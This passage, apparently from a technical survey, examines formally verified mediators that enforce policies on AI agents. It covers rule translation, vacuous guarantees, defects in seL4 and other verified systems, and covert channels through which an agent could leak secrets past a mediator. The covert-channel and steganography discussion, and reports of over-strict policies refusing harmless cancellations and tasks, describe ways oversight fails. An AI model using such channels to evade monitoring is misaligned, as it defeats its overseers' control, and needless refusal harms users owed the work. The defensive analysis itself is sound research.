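For some revisions, the proof of preservation is short. If the new policy has the same permissions in the same order, each with at least as many uses left, then it admits every sequence of calls that the old policy did. The proof is by induction on the calls. When the old policy counts a call against a permission, the new policy counts it against the same permission or an earlier one. If it is the same one, both policies lose a use of it. If it is an earlier one, the old policy must have had no uses of that permission left, or it would have used that permission too. Either way, the new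 policy still has at least as many uses of each permission left as the old one.

For less regular revisions, software proposes a relation between the old and new counters, and Lean checks that each charge under the old policy has a matching charge under the new one. When the designers tried these checks on 51 revisions, they certified all 21 that preserve every workflow and none of the 30 that do not. The result for the 30 is more dependable, because Lean has proved that any certified revision preserves every workflow, under assumptions such as that calls happen one at a time and tools return the same results under both policies. The result for the 21 may depend partly on the choice of revisions. The designers wrote all 51 themselves, and 24 are the possible orderings of one list of four permissions, so the figures don't measure how often real revisions break workflows.

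A certificate of preservation shows that the agent can still do everything it could do before a revision, but it doesn't show that the revision is safe. In the report task, raising the quota for directory lookups to two lets the agent confirm Alice's address before it sends the email, and this revision gets a certificate. Raising the quota for sending to two also gets a certificate, but it lets the agent send Alice a second email if a reviewer approves it, even though the user said to send only one.

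Agenra's designers look for violations of this kind by searching all sequences of events, up to a chosen length, in a model of the task. With one permitted send, the search covered 12.3 million states for sequences of up to eight events and found no violation. With two permitted sends, it found a violation, the second email. Each search took a little over two and a half minutes. Sequences of up to six events need only 66,575 states, so the number of states rises very steeply with length and the method suits small tasks.

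### From written rules to formal ones

Most organisations already have rules written in ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues tested whether a language model can turn such rules into a policy for FORGE, whose policies are written in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. They took the rules from the airline part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

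Their procedure includes several checks on the translation:

1. A model splits the written policy into numbered requirements. Every formal rule has to name the requirement it implements, and every requirement needs at least one rule.
2. A model that hasn't seen the original text describes each formal rule in ordinary language, so that differences from the requirement show up.
3. The software compares the rules' assumptions, such as who sends which kind of message, with recorded runs.
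4. A language model acting as judge reads the written policy and labels each decision in the recorded runs. The translators revise the formal policy until it agrees with the judge, or until they conclude that the judge made a mistake.

The researchers ran the whole procedure five times and tested each policy on three tasks they had not used to build it, with five trials per task.

| Policy | Successful trials, out of 15 |
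|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 14 |
| Translation 2 | 15 |
| Translation 3 | 15 |
| Translation 4 | 13 |
| Translation 5 | 10 |
| Written by hand | 15 |

The five translations succeeded in 67 of 75 trials (89.3%). Five more from an earlier version of the procedure had an average success rate of 85.3%. Only three of the ten matched the policy written by hand.

Seven of the eight failures were refused cancellations in the same task. Under the airline's rules, customers can qualify for a cancellation in several ways, such as having a business-class ticket, a booking less than 24 hours old, or travel insurance. Only those who qualify through insurance need a covered reason, such as illness. The main mistake was to demand a covered reason for every cancellation.

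Every translation matched the judge's decisions in all the recorded cases. The mistake went undetected because the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three violations. A rule that refuses every cancellation would have matched those decisions just as well.

The 89.3% figure probably overstates the quality of the translations, because task success mainly reveals rules that are too strict. If a translation drops a prohibition, the agent can still finish its task and get full marks. In 17 trials in the retail part of the benchmark, agents without a monitor looked at product data before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still got full marks. The translator and the judge were also the same model, so a misreading they shared would go unnoticed.

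Translating policies by hand also leaves gaps. Both the airline and the retail rules tell agents to make one tool call at a time, but the researchers' formal policies contain no such rule. Under those policies, agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of airline turns with tool calls and 20.4% of retail turns with tool calls. This is probably harmless in most cases, but it means the formal policies left a written requirement unenforced.

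Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, combine the two approaches. A language model drafted formal versions of the τ²-Bench rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The researchers proved that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate mathematical definition of the policy language. They state that the proofs don't catch errors or omissions in the drafting.

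In tests with five models, agents never executed a call that the formal policy forbids. A language model that judged the same runs by the original written rules still flagged 5.6% of them, compared with 9.7% without LeanGuard. When the agents also received an explanation of each refusal, the judge flagged 6.5%. The judge was itself one of the five models, and it is fallible. For example, it flagged data roaming for customers who, according to records it hadn't seen, were abroad.

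The researchers sorted the 182 flagged calls by whether the formal policy had a rule that covered them. For the 108 calls that had one, the judge and the policy differed on the facts or the customer's consent. Five calls only read data. The remaining 69 had no rule, but 23 of these concerned the order in which agents handled a customer's requests, which the written rules don't regulate either. The other 46 calls, such as those that transferred a customer to a human too early, may point to missing rules.

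The formal policy was also too strict in places. Two of its rules go further than the written ones, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped. Neither group of researchers counted how many of the formal rules were wrong, so neither project has a per-rule error rate.

### Rules that forbid nothing

A rule that looks sensible can be satisfied vacuously. Once an agent has read untrusted text, FORGE's policy for AgentDojo blocks it from sending anything to a destination that didn't come from the user or another trusted source. Palumbo and colleagues noticed that a call with an empty destination field would pass, because it contains no destination to check, so they added a rule that blocks such calls.

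The PocketFlow verification produced a vacuous guarantee that was harder to notice. Moon and Varshney had a language model write the specifications using a template with fields for what a safety property should cover. The template suited the file-reading workflow but had no dedicated fields for the important effects of the document-retrieval workflow.

When the model couldn't see the code, it used an existing field as a stand-in for the missing one, and the resulting property had real content. When it could see the code, it recognised the mismatch and left the field empty. Suppose, for illustration, that the field is a list L of the files the agent has read, and that the property is

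for every path p in L, p is in the permitted folder.

If nothing ever adds a path to L, this is true even when the agent reads every file on the computer, so Dafny correctly accepts the proof.

Both versions passed all three quality checks. Two of the checks alter the proof, but they test only the part showing that the program's state stays consistent, and that part was sound. The vacuous property was derived separately at the end, where none of the checks applied.

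Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety property applies to something in at least one run the program can reach. In the illustration, L would have to be non-empty in at least one such run. Withholding the code from the model also happened to prevent the vacuous property in this case, but a reader of the resulting specification has to know what the borrowed field now stands for.

A whole policy can be vacuous in a related sense, if it is safe only because the agent can't do anything useful. Agenra therefore searches for a useful run as well as a forbidden one. In the report task, a delivery takes six events (five tool calls and an approval), so the search finds no useful run of five events or fewer and reports "vacuous" instead of "safe" for those lengths.

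### Testing a specification

Programmers have long used mutation testing, which plants small errors in a program to check whether its tests detect them. The same method works for specifications. If a program with a planted error still satisfies its specification, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) introduces a tool that looks for such weaknesses in the specifications of Dafny programs.

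IronSpec, which Goldweber and colleagues published in 2024, instead makes small changes to the specification. If a program also satisfies a stricter version, the original may be too weak. According to *MutDafny*, this method found two faulty specifications in 14 Dafny methods. Moon and Varshney adapted their quality checks from IronSpec but changed only the proof, not the main theorem.

Agenra's designers applied the idea to policies. Of 67 systematic small changes, 5 made a policy allow something forbidden, 22 made it block useful work and 2 did both. Another 7 weren't valid policies, and the remaining 31 didn't change the results of their analysis. Those 31 are hard to interpret because some may be harmless, while others may affect behaviour that the analysis didn't cover.

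Mutation testing is good at finding rules that are slightly wrong, but much less useful for finding rules that nobody thought to write, because there is no existing rule to change.

Another method is to prove general properties of the policy itself, as Sistla and colleagues did for Tether. Sankar and colleagues did this for the policy template they use for DTap, a security benchmark. They proved that every call the policy admits uses a known tool and has a valid permission for each of its effects. If the call needs approval, it also has a confirmation that the agent hasn't used before. Such proofs guard against rules that are reasonable separately but interact badly. They also give reviewers something much shorter than the policy to judge, though someone still has to think of the property.

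Writing the policy twice can reveal what one version omits. Agenra's designers had also programmed a simpler guard directly for the report task, to compare with Agenra. When they replayed the agents' calls, this guard refused all five that the first policy had allowed. The same people wrote both, so it was luck that they didn't make the same omission twice. It would be a better test if different people wrote each version.

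### A policy that people can read and dispute

An explicit policy has an advantage over a model's trained behaviour because people can read it and object to it. Moon and Varshney argue that a narrow interface commits its designers to a visible position on what agents may do. They see it as a strength that others can contest this position, which is much harder with the results of training. The airline translations support this argument. After a cancellation failed, the researchers could find the condition responsible, compare it with the written rule and explain the difference. They could not have done this if a model had refused the cancellation because of its training, since there would have been no explicit condition to find.

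The advantage is smaller for people who can't read the policy. Few airline customers, and probably few airline managers, could check 583 lines of Lean. Agenra's designers haven't studied how easily developers write policies in their language. Plain-language descriptions of the rules would help, but each description is another translation that can be wrong.

Nobody can prove that a policy is complete. A proof would need a precise definition of W, the runs that people would accept, and that definition would just be another specification, so Heiser's point about specifications applies here too.

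People may not have decided what they want, either. Suppose the mail server reports an error after the agent tries to send Alice the report. Agenra counts the failed attempt, so the agent can't try again. That prevents Alice from getting the report twice if the error message was wrong, but she may get nothing. Dyad, by contrast, restores a use to its message quota when a message fails. Both rules are compatible with "once", and the user has probably never thought about which one they want.

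Some omissions are inevitable, so it matters what a system does when no rule covers an action. LeanGuard refuses any action without an explicit permission, so a missing permission tends to become obvious quickly. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on DTap, the agents had no permission to change anything, and LeanGuard wouldn't even let them register patients in the medical tasks. As a result, the agents failed 992 harmless tasks that they had completed without LeanGuard. That is a serious drawback, but anyone running the system would notice it on the first day. A missing prohibition in a policy that allows everything else can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Refusing by default seems the better choice for actions that are hard to undo, though it doesn't help when a permission is too broad. Agenra also refuses by default, but its first policy still let the agent send Alice the wrong text.

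## Defects found in verified systems

An end-to-end guarantee also requires that the mediator and the machine it runs on behave as the formal description assumes. Verified mediators for agents are too new to have a track record, but people have used, tested and attacked other verified software for more than fifteen years. The defects found in that software are probably the best guide to where a verified mediator would fail.

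### What the developers of seL4 have proved

The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the longest records of any verified system. It is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory. Drivers, file systems and networking run on top of it as ordinary programs. If an agent and its mediator ran as separate programs on seL4, the kernel would be responsible for stopping the agent from tampering with the mediator.

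The seL4 developers finished their proof of functional correctness on 29 July 2009. The proof shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, that was the day the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for an unfinished proof step, disappeared. According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

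Later work showed that the specification itself enforces integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission. In 2013, the developers also proved confidentiality, a form of information-flow control that prevents a program from learning data without permission.

The seL4 team also extended the proofs down to the binary code. The kernel is compiled with GCC, which nobody has verified, so separate tools prove that this particular binary behaves as the C code does. If GCC mistranslates the kernel, that proof should fail. The seL4 Foundation points out that in 2009 users still had to trust the compiler.

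Each proof applies to particular processors and configurations. Proofcraft (2026), a company that does much of the verification, announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors on 21 August 2026. In June it had finished the functional correctness proof, for RISC-V processors, of a version for systems that mix critical and less critical real-time tasks. The functional correctness proof of that version for 64-bit Arm is still in progress.

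None of the proofs covers a single kernel running across several processor cores, so a company that runs seL4 that way on an ordinary server is using an unverified configuration. The confidentiality proof applies only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor. Until 2026, developers had to fix the timetable for those turns in advance and could never change it, which made the guarantee hard to use. They can now load a new timetable while the system is running, for instance to give domains longer turns during start-up.

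### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions about the kernel and the machine. The last column below gives examples of what could happen if each one were false.

| Subject | What the proofs assume | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of processor instructions, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | The kernel could mix up the data of two programs when it switches between them |
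| Boot code | About 1,200 lines of code start the kernel in a correct state | A program could have access from the beginning that it should never have had |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages the processor's temporary copies of data and addresses correctly, and doing so doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour | The kernel could crash, or a program could keep using memory after losing permission |
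| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally | The kernel could read or change a different place in memory from the one in the proof |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody tampers with it | Any of the guarantees could fail |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly | A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel |
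| Side channels | The model includes every route by which information can leak | Secrets could leak by a route that isn't in the model |

The boot code is small, but the refinement proof applies only if that code starts the kernel in a state that matches the specification.

According to the entry on virtual memory, the developers have fully verified the mechanism that protects programs from each other, but that mechanism also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. They proved the conditions they believed were necessary for the kernel to do this correctly. Isabelle can't check whether they missed a condition, so they ask readers to trust that they didn't.

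Direct memory access is a practical concern for anyone building on seL4, because many network and storage devices use it. Developers can verify the drivers for these devices. Some machines also have hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, and Heiser describes a system that uses this hardware to contain unverified Linux drivers.

The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the assumption about side channels is false. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but only for the channels in its model. The model excludes timing channels, and researchers have measured timing leaks on seL4. Functional correctness and integrity don't depend on the side-channel assumption.

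The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle has checked them correctly. The Foundation considers the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble. Isabelle relies on a small amount of trusted code, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. The Foundation has somewhat less confidence in two of the automatic tools it uses for the binary code.

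### The defects fixed in July 2026

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes three security defects. Two of them affected verified configurations.

One defect could crash the whole system, and the Foundation rates it Critical. Programs can ask the kernel for cache maintenance, which brings the processor's temporary copies of data into line with main memory. On 32-bit Arm processors, the kernel didn't check whether the memory still had a valid address. If it didn't, the operation caused an error inside the kernel. Every earlier version had this defect, except when the kernel was configured to run in hypervisor mode, the processor mode for hosting guest operating systems.

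A program needs considerable authority over memory to cause the crash. Microkit and CAmkES, the two standard toolkits for building fixed systems on seL4, don't give their components that authority, but a more flexible system might well give it to some programs.

Only four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification rules out kernel crashes. He had also written that this depends on the proof's assumptions, and that qualification turned out to matter. If A stands for the assumptions and C for the claim that the kernel follows its specification, the theorem is

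A ⟹ C

The theorem assumes A, and part of A is that cache maintenance operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. The Foundation says this is true as long as the kernel uses these operations correctly, but here it used them incorrectly. A was therefore false, so the theorem was still true but did not cover that situation.

The missing check probably belongs in the kernel's ordinary C code, which the proof covers. The proof didn't require it because cache maintenance can't cause an error in the formal model. If the model had required memory to be mapped before each cache maintenance operation, the developers could not have completed the proof without adding the check. A false assumption about the hardware can therefore hide a mistake in the verified code.

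Gerwin (2024) said on the seL4 mailing list that a cache-maintenance defect on 64-bit Arm had affected every version from 5.0.0 until the fix in 13.0.0. This was a warning about the defect on 32-bit Arm, which lasted another two years. When an assumption fails on one kind of processor, it seems worth checking it on all the others.

The other defect in verified configurations was less serious. When the kernel switches between guest operating systems, it has to keep the contents of their registers (small storage locations inside the processor) separate. On Arm in hypervisor mode, it failed to do this properly for one register, so with the right timing one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The Foundation rates the defect Medium because it affects only that register. The proofs had assumed that switching works correctly. On 64-bit Arm the defect went back to version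 9.0.0, so it was present when Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for that architecture in 2025.

The worst defect was in a configuration that nobody had verified. On 64-bit Intel-compatible processors, a malicious guest and the program managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel, which would defeat all its protections. Neither the guest alone nor an ordinary program could do this. The defect affected versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0 when they hosted 64-bit guests, and the Foundation rates it Critical.

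### Other releases and the 2026 audit

Earlier releases have a similar pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixes security problems only in unverified parts of the kernel, including a crash in a multi-core configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixes another Critical crash, present since version 4.0.0, which affected only unverified support for guest operating systems on Intel-compatible processors.

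Verification also uncovers defects before the proof is finished. During the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, one engineer found a mistake in how the kernel restores timer settings, and another found it independently. The proofs for the real-time version revealed several of the less serious problems fixed in 16.0.0. These successes are easy to overlook because the proof succeeds once the defect is fixed.

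Later in 2026 the Foundation released version 17.0.0, which fixes problems in unverified configurations and follows an audit of code that verified configurations contain but the proofs don't cover. Anthropic reported several of the problems. Some of the changes affect security, and the Foundation recommends upgrading. The audit was well aimed, because this code had caused trouble in July. But it did not test the verified part, since it was deliberately limited to code outside the proofs.

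The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since integrity was proved. People have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the code that depends on assumptions about hardware and compilers. The verified code is about 10,000 lines, and the assembly and boot code together are about 1,500.

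This record is informative even though the proof rules out such defects, because the proof could have been wrong. Isabelle might have accepted an invalid step, or the formal account of C might not have matched the real language, and years of tests and use could have revealed either error. The Foundation runs hundreds of tests on every change to the code, including tests of whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

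However, the developers themselves decide what counts as a defect in verified code. They correctly attribute the cache problem to an assumption, but a user whose machine crashed might reasonably say that the kernel lacked a check.

### Three verified distributed systems

The seL4 record comes mostly from the people who built the kernel. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), an outside team, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, looked for defects in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Systems like these keep copies of data on several servers so that users can carry on when one server fails. The protocols that determine how the servers exchange updates are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

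The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- 3 in the verification tools;
- 2 in the specifications.

They found none in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for them.

Most of the shim bugs came from assuming too much about the surrounding system. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. Verdi's servers sometimes took a temporary error on opening a file to mean that the file didn't exist. A server that hit this error while restarting could respond as if most of its history were missing.

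Verdi also did not clearly mark where one command ended and the next began, so a client could disguise several commands as one. Mediators for agents need similar code to turn a model's text into requests, though in Moon and Varshney's design the verified loop limits the damage from mistakes in that code. Fonseca and colleagues found that all three systems had custom shim layers, and expected such code to contain undiscovered bugs. That probably applies to most of today's mediators too.

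One crash occurred in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory for its nested calls. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. Someone who relies on a mediator to keep working would want to know whether its proof covers memory use.

The specification bugs resemble the omissions in policies for agents. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The software did so anyway, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable this, it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because they understood the relevant consistency property differently. They added a comment explaining what the specification leaves out.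 In Chapar, a sample program contained a check that was always true because it tested a condition the program had just established.

The bugs in the tools are more alarming because they could have made any proof worthless. Incompatible libraries in IronFleet's package made the prover crash. The build program read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and not the next one, which reported the crash, so it marked code as verified even if the code asserted something plainly false. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Neither this nor the other serious tool bug was in the part of the verifier that checks proofs.

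An easy precaution is to give the verifier something false and confirm that it reports an error. Fonseca and colleagues added such tests to their toolkit. Moon and Varshney's quality checks have the same benefit.

To see what verification had prevented, the researchers also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 significant bugs, 12 were in the protocols. These counts aren't directly comparable with those for the verified systems, which were small prototypes with few users. But all four unverified systems had at least one protocol bug that year, so it is impressive that the verified ones had none.

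In the same figures, protocol bugs were only about 2% of the total, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. Protocol bugs may be more serious than most, but a proof of the protocol alone would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place. A proof of a mediator's core could also leave most of its bugs in place if they are in parsers and tool wrappers.

### A verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler whose translation steps are largely verified. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and 10 other compilers with randomly generated programs.

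Researchers built Csmith, a tool that generates C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced incorrect code.

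For CompCert, one of the programs contained this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into a very large positive number. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, the part that first interprets the source code, which nobody had verified. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part to cover some of this work.

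Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the formal description didn't include this limit, so CompCert could produce that instruction with a number too large to fit. The developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such instructions. It did, so no incorrect program resulted. The researchers also found a handful of cases in which CompCert crashed.

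The Csmith researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. They found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers they tested, including 49 in GCC and 75 in LLVM. This was a fair test of CompCert's proofs because Csmith was designed mainly to find middle-end bugs, and the researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert.

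### A Wi-Fi protocol with a security proof

WPA2 was the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks in 2017. A device joining a network exchanged four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had published a mathematical proof in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within Wi-Fi range could make many devices reinstall a key they were already using. Reinstalling the key reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. When values repeated, the attacker could decrypt some of the traffic. Manufacturers fixed the problem with software updates.

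The proof was still correct, because it guaranteed only that the key would stay secret, and the attacker never learned it. But the proof didn't describe when a device should install the key, so it couldn't rule out installing the same key twice. It also didn't guarantee that messages would stay private, which is what people had wanted.

### Whether any proof was false

The table below sorts the cases by what failed. "Specification" means the proved statement was weaker than what people wanted. "Assumption" means the proof relied on something false or incomplete. "Unverified neighbour" means the mistake was in code or configuration that nobody had verified. The last two overlap, since an assumption is often false because of a mistake in neighbouring code.

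The table also includes two cases from 2026 that involve agents: the gaps in how Tether interprets commands and the vacuous guarantee in the PocketFlow verification.

| Case | Number | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 16.0.0, system crash and register defect | 2 | Assumption |
| seL4 16.0.0, code execution in the kernel | 1 | Unverified neighbour |
| seL4 13.0.0 and 14.0.0, system crashes | 3 | Unverified neighbour |
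| seL4 17.0.0, problems fixed after the audit | not counted | Assumption or unverified neighbour |
| Distributed systems, memory exhaustion in Verdi | 1 | Assumption |
| Distributed systems, other shim bugs | 10 | Unverified neighbour |
| Distributed systems, verification tools | 3 | Assumption |
| Distributed systems, specifications | 2 | Specification |
| CompCert, front end | 6 | Unverified neighbour |
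| CompCert, description of the processor | 2 | Assumption |
| WPA2, repeated key installation | 1 | Specification |
| PocketFlow, guarantee about nothing | 1 | Specification |
| Tether, interpretation of commands | not counted | Unverified neighbour |

Of the 32 numbered defects, 20 were in unverified neighbouring components, 8 involved assumptions and 4 involved specifications. No proved statement turned out to be false. The bugs in IronFleet's tools came closest, because they could have led someone to believe a false statement, but the researchers found no case of this.

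This defence would be weak if developers could invent a new assumption after every defect. seL4's published list includes cache management, so a careful buyer could have asked how well anyone had tested it. Verdi's need for enough memory was an implicit assumption, which a buyer would have been much less likely to spot. A published list of assumptions is therefore valuable in itself, and it gives testers a place to start.

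The sample is biased toward famous systems whose developers are among the best in the field. Failed verification projects rarely become well-known products, and proof errors that someone corrects before release don't appear in a list of defects. The seL4 cases come from the developers' own release notes. The numbers in the table also depend on where people looked and how hard, so they don't show how likely a new system is to have defects.

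The searches of the verified parts are more reliable evidence than the total defect counts. Fonseca and colleagues tried hard to find protocol bugs, and Yang and colleagues used a tool especially suited to finding mistakes in the proved part of CompCert. Neither search found any, although similar searches elsewhere found many.

seL4 is probably a more favourable case than an agent's mediator, because it is a small kernel with a short list of assumptions that specialists have reviewed for years. Tether's policy engine also has proofs, but it depends on an unverified Linux kernel and on new software that interprets what commands do. Someone with a limited testing budget would do well to spend most of it on the kernel and that software.

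## Information that escapes through permitted messages and refusals

The seL4 Foundation concedes that one of its assumptions is false, because secrets can leak by routes that its formal model leaves out. Mediators for agents need the same assumption, but it is harder to satisfy because an agent's job often includes writing to people outside the company. A mediator can check who will receive a message and how secret its sources are. It has much more trouble with information conveyed by the agent's choice between permitted messages or by the mediator's refusal of a request.

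### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would usually never know, whereas a program that did its job badly would leave wrong results as evidence. The confinement problem is to prevent such leaks whatever the program does. Lampson accepted that a misbehaving program might stop working under confinement, much as a mediator may block a hostile agent's work.

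He divided the possible routes into three kinds. The agent examples in the last column are modern equivalents.

| Kind of channel | What it is | Lampson's example | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Something the system stores, which the program can change and an outsider can read | A temporary file | A shared folder |
| Legitimate | An output that the program needs for its job | The bill for its services | An email to a customer |
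| Covert | Something that nobody intended for passing information | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The time the agent takes to reply |

Later researchers have used "covert channel" more broadly, and they often divide such channels into storage and timing channels.

Access controls can close most storage channels once somebody has found them. For the other two kinds, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down until its effect on the computer matched what the customer had specified. A company can mask the output of an agent that sends form letters, but not of one whose job is to compose letters, because somebody else would then have to write them.

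Lampson expected an operating system to have a large but finite number of channels. He doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system, which is a serious problem for a guarantee that depends on doing so.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what users can see, which avoids the need for a list of channels. Under this definition, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

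Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who entered it. Write ⟦w⟧ᵤ for what user u sees after the system has processed w, and P_G(w) for the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ

for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose Anna can enter the command `freeze`, which secretly stops a company's payments, and Ben, an outsider, can enter `status`. Three possible systems might show Ben the following:

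| Commands | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben enters `status` | open | closed | open |
| Anna enters `freeze`, then Ben enters `status` | open | closed | closed |

Deleting Anna's command turns the second sequence into the first, so the definition requires both answers to be the same. Systems A and B pass this test, but System C fails because Ben can tell whether Anna has frozen the payments.

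Detecting this leak requires comparing two runs of system C, which is why noninterference is a hyperproperty. If Anna does nothing, Ben sees "open", as he would with system A. If she freezes the payments, he sees "closed", as he would with system B. Either run alone could have come from a secure system.

A proof has to cover every pair of runs, but it can do so one step at a time. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, describe conditions that are sufficient. They use a relation between states that "look alike" to Ben:

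- In two states that look alike, Ben sees the same output.
- The same command takes two states that look alike to two states that again look alike.
- A command from Anna takes any state to one that looks the same to Ben.

By induction, removing Anna's commands then never changes what Ben sees. System C can't meet all three conditions under any relation, because `freeze` affects the answer to a later `status`.

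Anyone who buys a system with a noninterference proof should ask which version of noninterference its developers proved. Nelson and colleagues sorted eleven specifications of verified systems into four categories, and only four of the eleven used the original definition. seL4 has a variant called nonleakage, which limits what one program can learn about another's data but may not hide that the other program has done something. For an agent, such a guarantee could hide what a personnel file contains without hiding that the agent opened it.

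As with seL4's confidentiality proof, the guarantee covers only what is visible in the model, which may not include when Ben's answer appears. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded anything users learn outside the system and any secrets they can infer by combining facts they are allowed to know.

Many useful agents can't fully satisfy noninterference. For example, an agent that sends Alice the public fields of a private report must let the report influence what she sees. Designers can permit a controlled release at one designated point and prove that no information escapes elsewhere. The remaining risk then depends on how much information can pass through that point.

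### How much a channel can carry

For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson mentioned the less demanding alternative of limiting the capacity of the covert channels. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, whatever encoding the sender and receiver use. Claude Shannon introduced the concept in 1948 for ordinary communication. According to *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), capacity later became the standard measure of how serious a covert channel is.

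Suppose an outsider can observe a signal with two possible values, and that noise turns it into the wrong value a fraction p of the time. The capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 11% errors, the two parts of H are about 0.35 and 0.15, so C is about 0.5. The errors remove half the capacity because the receiver doesn't know which values are wrong. With 50% errors, the signal would be noise and C would be zero.

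If the sender can use the signal 100 times a second, the channel carries up to 50 bits a second:

| Secret | Size in bits | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | About 5 seconds |
| A megabyte of documents | 8 million | About 44 hours |
| A gigabyte of records | 8 billion | About 5 years |

These times are theoretical limits, and a real sender would need somewhat longer.

A rate limit protects large secrets. A company with a huge customer database might reasonably tolerate this channel if the database were its only secret, but the same limit is nearly useless for an encryption key. For a 256-bit key to take a year to leak, the company would have to reduce the channel to about 0.7 bits a day, around six million times slower than it is now. A competitor may want something even smaller, such as whether a merger is going ahead, and a single use of the signal gives the right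 answer 89% of the time.

Replacing secrets regularly makes a rate limit more useful. Suppose the channel carries one bit a minute and the company generates a new random 256-bit key every hour. An outsider can then learn at most 60 bits of any key, which leaves at least 2¹⁹⁶ possibilities, far too many to try. This doesn't help with secrets that nobody can replace, such as a medical diagnosis.

The limit also applies only to channels that somebody has found and measured. If an agent can use several channels at once, their capacities may add up. Lampson observed that noise alone doesn't close a channel, because a suitable code can send information through it reliably as long as the program has any effect at all.

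### What a message means to its reader

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden reads every message between them and delivers only those that look harmless. If the prisoners share a convention that the warden doesn't know, they can hide information in the messages he delivers.

A mediator is in the warden's position. It can verify that an email is going to an approved customer and that its label permits this. But the email's meaning depends partly on what the customer already knows or has agreed, and none of that is in the request, the policy or the mediator's state. A more sophisticated text check has the same problem, and so does a human reviewer, such as the user at PerMIT's confirmation gate.

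Labels help because they can stop a message altogether. If the mediator blocks all the agent's messages to outsiders once it has read something sensitive, a shared convention is useless. The problem remains when the policy permits a message after the agent has seen a secret, either because the recipient is allowed to know some things but not others or because the company has approved a controlled release.

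A company can still limit how much the choice of message reveals. If the agent chooses among N possibilities that the recipient can tell apart, its choice carries at most log₂ N bits. An agent that may send one of three fixed replies, or none, can convey at most two bits each time, not counting anything conveyed by timing. Free text allows so many variations that the limit offers little protection. Trident's influence budget uses the same kind of count, but it limits the information that passes from untrusted text to the planner, not from the agent to an outsider.

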